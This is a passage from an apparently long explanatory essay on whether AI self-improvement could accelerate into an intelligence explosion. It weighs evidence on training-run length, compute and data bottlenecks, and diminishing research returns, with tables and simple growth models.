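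Some improvements skip most of these steps. Engineers can rewrite a model's scaffold, meaning the instructions and tools around it, in an afternoon without training the model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of a self-improvement loop its "generation time". It ranges from seconds for an AI that redesigns its own scaffold, through months for better pretraining, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced lithography machines. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

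### Half a million lines in eleven days

A complete rewrite used to be one of the slowest jobs in software, but in 2026 AI agents made two large ones much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude, or nearly 49,000 lines a day.

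*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer drove most of the work, with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which would make this one roughly three to seven times as fast.

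Both projects were easier than designing something new, because the old program already did most of what the new one had to do and engineers could compare the two. Still, they are evidence against the claim that large software is always slow to redesign. AI companies could presumably rebuild the programs that train and run their models at a similar pace.

A faster programmer can shorten the training of the models themselves only by making it more efficient. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did this in 2025. Its language models propose changes to a program, a computer scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

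*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that its system sped up an important piece of the code used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 percent. The work took days instead of the weeks that expert engineers would have needed. But Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 percent, which saves less than a day on a 90-day run. Amdahl's law implies that this code took up about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. A large saving would require many such improvements across the training process, or a better way to train.

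### Why do training runs take months?

Developers choose how long to train a model. Epoch AI found in July 2025 that training times for the largest language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. A longer run gets more computation out of the same chips, but it also commits the developer to the methods and hardware available at the start, when someone who starts later can use better ones.

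Suppose a developer with a fixed number of chips wants the best possible model by a certain date, and starts training T years before it. The amount of calculation grows in proportion to T. But if methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, starting T years early makes each calculation only e^(−gT) times as useful as it would be on the final day. The developer therefore wants the largest value of

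T × e^(−gT)

which occurs when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the calculation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, which is 8.6 months. On the trend in 2025, the longest runs would reach this limit around 2027.

The formula also implies that training runs should be shorter when progress is faster. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as Epoch AI assumed, the best length would fall to about one month. A developer who trained for nine months would finish with a model that was long out of date.

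Training runs of about a month already look possible for some leading models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would finish 10^26 operations in 29 days. More chips could shorten the run, but only to a point, because some training steps must happen one after another.

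### If every generation has to start from scratch

Even a month's wait could slow the software loop if each AI could make its successor only slightly better and every successor had to be trained from scratch. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson answer this objection in Forethought's report on the loop, arguing that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train with the equivalent of ten times as much compute. Progress can keep accelerating as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last.

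Eth and Davidson add that a developer would have a strong reason to make this choice during an explosion, because a model that took months to train would be obsolete by the time it was finished. They also accept that it might not work, because progress might depend on long training runs that nobody can shorten.

Davidson estimated how much shorter training runs would delay acceleration in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His rough guess is that, without counting training time, software efficiency must double five times for the pace of progress to double. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires one more doubling that goes into speed instead of a better model. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 percent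 longer.

The extra doubling matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace doubled with every doubling of software, retraining would raise the number of software doublings needed to double the pace from one to two.

This estimate assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all of the research while a training run still lasts 30 or 100 days. Software at first improves about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite software quality. In reality, some limit would stop the improvement earlier.

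| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion last about twice as long if the first run takes 30 days, and more than three times as long if it takes 100 days. Davidson calls this a rough research note, so its exact figures deserve little weight. But the comparison suggests that the length of training runs when AI takes over the research could change how long the explosion lasts by many months.

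Ord doubts that training times can keep shrinking towards zero. Davidson's model reaches infinity only because the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about engineers who run on their own chips. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and the total improvement that year is finite however much each round adds.

Ord thinks such a minimum is likely, but it would not necessarily make progress slow. If each trip took a month and doubled the quality of the software, the software would improve about 4,000-fold in a year. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up while the trips got shorter, continue at a high but steady rate once they could get no shorter, and then level off near some limit on intelligence or efficiency. The nine months of manufacturing in the earlier chip example are the same kind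 of minimum, but much longer.

### Improving the same model again

Developers can also avoid pretraining for a while by giving an existing model more of the training that comes afterwards. Evidence of how much this can achieve comes from data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 on "pretraining loss", a measure of how badly a network predicts text before any further training. Kaplan compared it with an overall capability score that combines many tests. IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

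| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4o at predicting text and scored 10 points higher. The o3 model scored 22 points higher with almost no improvement in prediction. Its gain came mainly from reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its next two versions were nearly equal at predicting text, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 between June 2024 and February 2025.

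Equal losses show that large gains in ability can come from parts of training other than pretraining. The company could still have pretrained a new network that was no better at predicting text than the old one.

Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go, and developers are still trying to improve pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models on Anthropic's chart, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower pretraining loss than earlier ones and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the strongest released Claude model. Three internal models in four months also suggest that Anthropic overlaps its training runs or keeps some short.

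### How fast has software improved?

Estimates of the yearly gain from software range from about threefold to more than tenfold, largely because they measure different things. One method measures how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that this amount halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, not counting improvements in the training that follows pretraining.

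Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year. They placed models and tests on a common scale, then compared the compute that older and newer models needed to reach the same ability. The scores came from finished models, so they included gains from further training. At this rate, if a model took 90 days to train, a model of equal ability would take 15 days on the same chips a year later. Developers have mostly used such gains to train better models rather than to shorten training.

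The other common method is to track the price of running a finished model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost fell faster for a science test for PhD students. Answering with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had dropped to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year.

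Prices can fall for reasons other than better software. Chips get cheaper, and competition reduces profit margins. Developers also train small models to imitate large ones, which makes an existing ability cheaper without improving the best model. The measured rate of decline also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on another.

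Lambert thinks falling prices are weak evidence about intelligence in general. He writes that AI companies treat well-known tests as training goals and pay up to millions of dollars for practice data that looks almost identical to the questions. The price of reaching a given score can then fall while other abilities improve less. This criticism applies most strongly to prices measured on a single test. The scale Ho and colleagues built depends less on any one test, but companies may have trained for many of the tests in it.

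Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but he doesn't give a yearly rate. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its experience may not be typical. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with small training runs if finding better algorithms takes many experiments.

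Software progress is hard to separate from growth in compute because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that measured only the larger gain would credit the algorithm with an improvement that also depended on more compute. Much of that improvement would not have appeared on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months, when their compute has grown only a little, so the error in their own estimates is probably small. He wants them to publish the measurements so that others can check.

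## Does research need more computing power to use more researchers?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of them would be queuing to run experiments. Many sceptics of the software loop think this would stop it, because software could improve only as fast as the chips could test new ideas, however much thinking AI supplied.

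Thinking can replace some tests, though. A researcher with more time can work out in advance which ideas will probably fail, or design one experiment that answers several questions. So the objection depends on how easily thinking can replace compute.

### What a hundredfold increase in thinking would buy

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). They often use it in a formula called a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be the amount of thinking and K the amount of compute, and set both to 1 today. If they matter equally at the start, research output Y is

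Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L). The table shows what happens if compute stays at 1 while thinking grows:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits output no matter how much thinking is added. At 0.5, a hundred times as much thinking almost doubles output, and a billion times as much would increase it hardly any further.

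In other industries, economists usually find that labour and equipment are complements. Tom Davidson reviews their estimates of the elasticity of substitution in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap AI progress at between 2 and 100 times its present pace. One estimate of 0.7, for American manufacturing, implies a cap of five or six times.

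Davidson doubts that these numbers apply to AI research. They come from industries where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change the ratio of thinking to compute by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of a factory hiring more workers, not of its workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. And studies over longer periods find higher elasticities, perhaps because industries invent methods that suit whatever they have plenty of.

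### Four companies and two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI companies. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

They looked at how the companies responded to prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, companies buy more compute per employee, and the increase is larger if they can easily swap one for the other. A 10 percent rise in the relative cost of researchers leads to 21 percent more compute per employee if σ is 2, but only 5 percent more if σ is 0.5.

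Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways. The compute version treats all calculations on research chips as equally useful and gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so thinking replaces compute easily. The full-size version counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models and gives −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

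The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while full-size experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, which buyers do when they are using something to replace the alternative. But the compute needed for the largest models grew faster than its price fell. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest model needs a hundred times as much, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. In the full-size version, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising faster than pay, which suggests that they could not easily do without it.

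Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculations with different data and assumptions (standard errors in brackets):

| Data used | Compute version | Full-size version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

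The full-size version gives an estimate of about zero or less every time. The compute version is less stable. Its estimate falls below 1 with the other way of calculating prices, implying that thinking and compute are complements.

The data are also rough. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates would not change if the true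 ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it shifted over the decade. The full-size version could be badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. They have better data for the compute version, but if it were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result. Both also co-wrote the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive.

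### Must experiments grow with the largest models?

The disagreement is about whether useful experiments must get bigger as the largest models do. A company can divide its chips among many researchers if small experiments remain informative, but if only experiments near full size are informative, it can run only a few, however many researchers it has.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute went into the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have developed about half of the improvements with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They could also have developed about half on eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute, often because they were faster ways of doing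 the same mathematics.

One of the 36 was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The experiments in the original 2017 paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. A single H100, running at 40 percent of its top speed, could repeat them in about 28 hours.

However, experiments have been growing. Barnett found that, excluding experiments that needed almost no calculation, their compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. After ten years at those rates, experiments would use about 10,000 times as much compute but be about 300 times smaller relative to the models they were meant to improve. Researchers seem to have managed with tests that shrank relative to the models but still grew in absolute terms.

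The difference affects how many experiments a workforce of AI researchers could run at once. If OpenAI used all of the roughly 600,000 chips it had for training and experiments to run eight-chip experiments, it could run about 75,000 at once. Barnett calculates that on current trends the median improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. The same chips could run only about 600 experiments of that size at once.

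Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute research takes. They leave out unpublished failed experiments, later tests of whether an improvement also helped larger models, and private research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, the researchers behind these papers had little reason to save compute and might have managed with less if it had been scarce.

### What small experiments miss

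A small test is misleading if an idea works differently in a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested how often this happens. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed. These improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Even with others from published research, the total at small scale was below a hundredfold.

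They attribute most of the gap to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The larger change was the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. In their tests, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extend the trend to the training runs of 2023, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That is a long extrapolation, because none of their own networks had more than 29 million parameters.

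This supports the sceptics on one point, since a software loop on a fixed stock of chips would miss such gains. But it is weaker evidence that researchers need large experiments to make discoveries. A small test would have shown that the transformer was better than the LSTM, though it would have greatly understated the difference. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped by about the same factor at every size.

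The other change corrected a mistake that came partly from small experiments. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Their rule put too much into the model, and larger experiments in 2022 showed that the two should grow together. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the original models and to details such as which parameters Kaplan and his colleagues had counted. More careful thinking might have caught some of these mistakes without more chips. For much of the range that developers used, the mistake wasted less than nine-tenths of the compute, which was expensive but did not stop progress.

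*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute matters most for the best models. Over the period it covers, training compute for frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic advances shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Efficiency gains were much larger for weaker models, with the compute needed for a modest level of ability falling by a factor of up to 8,000. But the analysis leaves out reasoning models, which may be one reason Kaplan wrote in late 2026 that algorithms had dominated recent progress.

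Davidson argues from recent history that AI progress does not depend on full-size tests. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments at close to full size. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, since the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the matter unsettled. They think more research could improve extrapolation from small tests, but accept that small tests may reveal little about what works in ever larger models.

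### Better experiments from the same chips

A workforce with plenty of time to think could use its chips more carefully than people do. It could stop unpromising experiments early, use smaller models for the rest and make every part of the software faster. Davidson also expects better researchers to have better ideas to test. In a survey he reports, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times.

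For these reasons, he thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, compute hardly matters at first but matters a great deal later. A hundredfold increase in thinking speeds up research 6 times at the lower end and 10 times at the upper end. A 100,000-fold increase speeds it up 20 times at the lower end and 316 times at the upper end. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year despite the shortage of chips.

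These savings have limits. Suppose nine out of ten experiments fail, and a perfect judge of ideas could skip all the failures. The same chips would then test ten times as many good ideas, but better judgement could not raise that number further. To test more ideas on the same chips, a company would have to make each experiment use less computing power.

If better algorithms make training twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many test models of a given ability with the same computing power. But its main training run also becomes twice as efficient and produces a better model. If the test models have to keep up with that model, the company can run no more useful experiments than before. Better algorithms therefore allow more useful experiments only if small tests are good enough, which is the point in dispute.

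Compute could hold back progress even without a hard ceiling. The examples so far assumed that thinking and compute matter equally. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, however, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. If spending reflects how much each input contributes and σ is 1, a hundredfold increase in thinking speeds up research only 4.6 times instead of 10. In their calculation, this cuts the returns to extra thinking to a third, which would be too little for the software loop to keep accelerating. They stress that the underlying data are poor.

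AI companies already have to divide their chips between running AI models that do research and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for coding grew a hundredfold in six months in 2026. OpenAI evidently thought AI labour was worth taking chips from other research. But it did not say how large the share had become, and a hundredfold increase from a very low level may still leave most of the chips for experiments.

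### A mind that trains on one chip

The shortage of compute would matter much less if a different kind of AI needed very little of it. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects such an AI. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, and that researchers will eventually discover a much simpler and more powerful way for AI to learn. He guesses that a system using it could be trained from scratch to human level on roughly one gaming chip.

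His main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the brain fit into a fairly small genome. Like Yudkowsky, he notes that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets, all with the same brain design.

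If Byrnes is right, every experiment could be full-size, and a company with 600,000 chips could run hundreds of thousands of them at once. It might not need many researchers. He guesses that getting this kind of AI from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. The sceptic's comparison with thousands of researchers would then be irrelevant, and a small team could get ahead of everyone else even without recursive self-improvement.

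The brain is strong evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show how hard such learning is to discover. Byrnes himself notes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without finding out how the cortex learns. His estimate of one chip also depends on his views about what the brain calculates, which many researchers would dispute.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable idea. Byrnes answers that hard problems can have simple solutions that take people a long time to see. For example, researchers were confused for decades about how to work out causes from data before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Another objection is that language models will discover the new kind of AI themselves. Byrnes expects them to be no more than useful tools in that search, but if he is wrong, today's systems could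 discover ones that need far less computing power.

### Where the answers can be checked

People also learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. Until AI learns as efficiently, data will be a second scarce resource, and more chips cannot always make up for a shortage of it. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

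In fields where a computer can check the answers, reinforcement learning lets a machine produce its own training data. In mathematics, it can even invent the problems it trains on. The same approach works for games, and DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. It also suits much of AI research, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the model improved. Getting more data then mainly takes more compute.

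A company cannot do this as easily in fields such as biology, where the answer may depend on how living cells behave. An AI could propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test them in the laboratory and then in patients. The results would come only as fast as the experiments could be run, and reasoning could not remove the errors in them.

Even AI research may depend on knowledge that is hard to collect. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed points to skills such as coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computer clusters. He imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He thinks gathering enough recordings to begin training an AI would take months, and the first attempt would fail. He thinks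 such delays could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that experts are already the main shortage. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply is limited. He warned that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

Davidson is more optimistic. He expects researchers to find a way for AI to learn from less data, since the human brain shows that this is possible. An AI that had learned to master many different digital tasks might then need only a few examples from the physical world. He also thinks spending on data will help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year buying it from outside suppliers. Sceptics reply that an AI practising in a simulation cannot learn what the simulation leaves out, and that today's models do not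 understand messy real situations well enough to simulate them.

If the sceptics are right, an explosion might begin in only some fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could rapidly get better at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at medicine or running a company. But they add that this progress might spread to other fields, because a system built to improve algorithms could discover how to learn from much less data.

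## Does each improvement get harder faster than the machine gets better?

Even with plenty of chips and data, AI could run short of improvements it is clever enough to find. Each generation would be better at research than the last, but earlier generations would already have made the easier discoveries. Progress speeds up if research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement, but slows down if the difficulty grows faster, even if machines do all the work.

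### Naam's calculation

Besides the example of Intel, Naam used one from chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Nobody tries to solve the exact equations for more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest approximations, the amount of calculation grows with the square of the problem's size, so a problem ten times as large takes a hundred times as much.

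Naam asked what would happen if designing a mind were like this. In his corrected version, an AI twice as able as the whole team that built it could design a successor about 40 percent better than itself. The next one would be 19 percent better than that, and the gains would keep shrinking. His first answer, in 2014, was that the successor would be only 70 percent as able as the AI that designed it, because he had divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied. That answer can't be right, since a machine more able than its makers should at least match their work.

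Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a second post in which Naam measures intelligence by the ability to do AI research. Suppose a mind of level 1 can build a mind of level 2 in one generation, and difficulty grows with the square of the level. Building level 2 then takes 2² = 4 units of work, so a level-1 mind does 4 units per generation. A level-2 mind does twice as much, 8 units, which is enough to build a mind of level √8, or 2.83. That mind does 11.3 units and builds one of level 3.36. In general,

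next level = 2 × √(present level)

The sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 and approaches 4. A level-4 mind does 16 units of work, just enough to build another level-4 mind.

Naam concluded that self-improvement runs away only if difficulty grows in proportion to intelligence, or very nearly so. But the level where improvement stops depends heavily on how steeply difficulty rises. If difficulty grows with the cube of intelligence, improvement stops at 2.83 times the starting level. With the power 1.5 it stops at 8 times, and with the power 1.1 at 2,048 times. A machine 2,048 times as good at AI research as its first ancestor would still be worrying, although reaching even half that level would take 25 generations.

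A blog series from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes a similar argument from chess, where returns also diminish. If the speed of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time T is roughly proportional to T × log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. The author finds it very plausible that designing machines has similarly diminishing returns, but accepts that nobody knows.

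### What the calculation leaves out

In Naam's model, every mind works for the same fixed period. A level-4 mind that worked for two periods would do 32 units of work and could build a mind of level 5.66.

Each mind also has to design its successor from nothing, whereas real researchers start from the existing design. Suppose instead that each mind does only the extra work, so that going from level 1 to level 2 takes 3 units (4 minus 1). The sequence then becomes 1, 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72, and each later generation adds about 1.5 levels. This removes the ceiling, but progress is steady, so there is still no explosion.

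Gwern points to another assumption, that resources never grow. That assumption might hold for an AI confined to a single computer, but a capable AI could probably get access to more computers. In Naam's original model, if each generation had 1,000 times as much computing power and did 1,000 times as much work with it, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 4,000.

Resources matter even more if they grow along with ability. Suppose software twice as good lets a developer run twice as many copies on the same chips. When both the ability of each copy and the number of copies double, the work they do quadruples, which is just enough to keep up if difficulty grows with the square of ability. If each generation also starts from the last one's design, ability doubles every generation (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). If difficulty rose slightly more slowly, every generation would bring a larger percentage gain than the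 one before.

### Are the problems really that hard?

Gwern reconstructs the broader argument that hard problems will keep AI weak. An intelligent agent mostly faces problems that get steeply harder as they get larger, so it can solve only small ones. Even the best agent can solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can, and the slightly greater rewards it earns have only small long-term effects. If that is true of every AI, all AIs together will have a small effect.

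He rejects the opening premise because proofs that a problem is hard usually concern perfect answers in the worst case. One example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. An exact method that works for every possible map quickly becomes impractical as cities are added, but people have found the shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest for 1.9 million cities around the world. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot doesn't need to see as well as a person.

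Gwern disputes the claim that the best agent would be only slightly ahead, arguing that two agents can face the same rise in difficulty and still perform very differently. Better code and specialised chips can make a program run orders of magnitude faster. The faster agent would also eventually reach problems too hard for it, but by then it might have solved much larger ones than its rival.

He also argues that slightly better solutions can bring much larger rewards. A runner who is one percent faster than everyone else wins every race. Small advantages can also add up over time, and many copies of an AI can have a large effect even if each has only a modest one.

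These replies convincingly rebut the idea that steep difficulty would keep AI from having much effect, but they don't show that self-improvement would accelerate. A machine could outperform people at every task and still take longer to make each improvement to itself than the one before.

### Fishing in a deep pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues from the history of research that discoveries get harder to make. He compares discovery to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and the deeper, shrewder ones are left. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Spending on farm research in rich countries rose by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth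 in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

His best-known example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry put in about eighteen times as much research effort.

Thorstad thinks AI researchers would have some advantage here, because human researchers spend longer and longer learning what is already known. But he argues that the difficulty comes mainly from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI researchers would also run out of easy discoveries. Even a small fall in productivity would add up to a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

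Thorstad also stresses how much growth an intelligence explosion would need. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He describes a model from Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim of such fast growth needs very strong evidence, and warns against extending a rising curve too far. A model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed and forecasters now expect the population to level off.

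Ord replies to the population example that, as far as he knows, nobody who works on these models expects anything to become infinite. A model of accelerating growth can still be accurate for a long time before something stops the growth from accelerating. He cites research by the economist Michael Kremer showing that the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size over much of the last million years. If AI accelerated in a similar way and levelled off only after improving many thousandfold, the explosion would still have happened, even though the forecast of infinity was wrong.

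Diminishing returns alone don't settle the matter either. Thorstad notes that many models of an explosion already include them. These models compare the rise in difficulty with the growth of the AI workforce.

### Labour against difficulty

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. The standard growth model is

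growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ is again the gain from adding researchers, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 1, software that is twice as good is twice as hard to improve by another 10 percent.

While people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

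growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort.

The ratio r is the number of doublings in software quality that offset the effect of one doubling of research labour on the growth rate. Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of quality divides it by 2^β, so after r doublings in quality the growth rate is back where it started. If λ is 1, r is also the number of doublings in quality gained from each doubling of all the research effort so far.

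In a fully automated loop, one doubling in quality brings one doubling in labour. If that labour pays for more than one further doubling in quality, progress accelerates. If it pays for less than one, progress fades. The table shows how many months have passed after each number of doublings, if the first takes six months and λ is 1:

| Doublings in software quality | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
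| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 186 | 30 | 17 |
| 10 | 6,138 | 60 | 20 |

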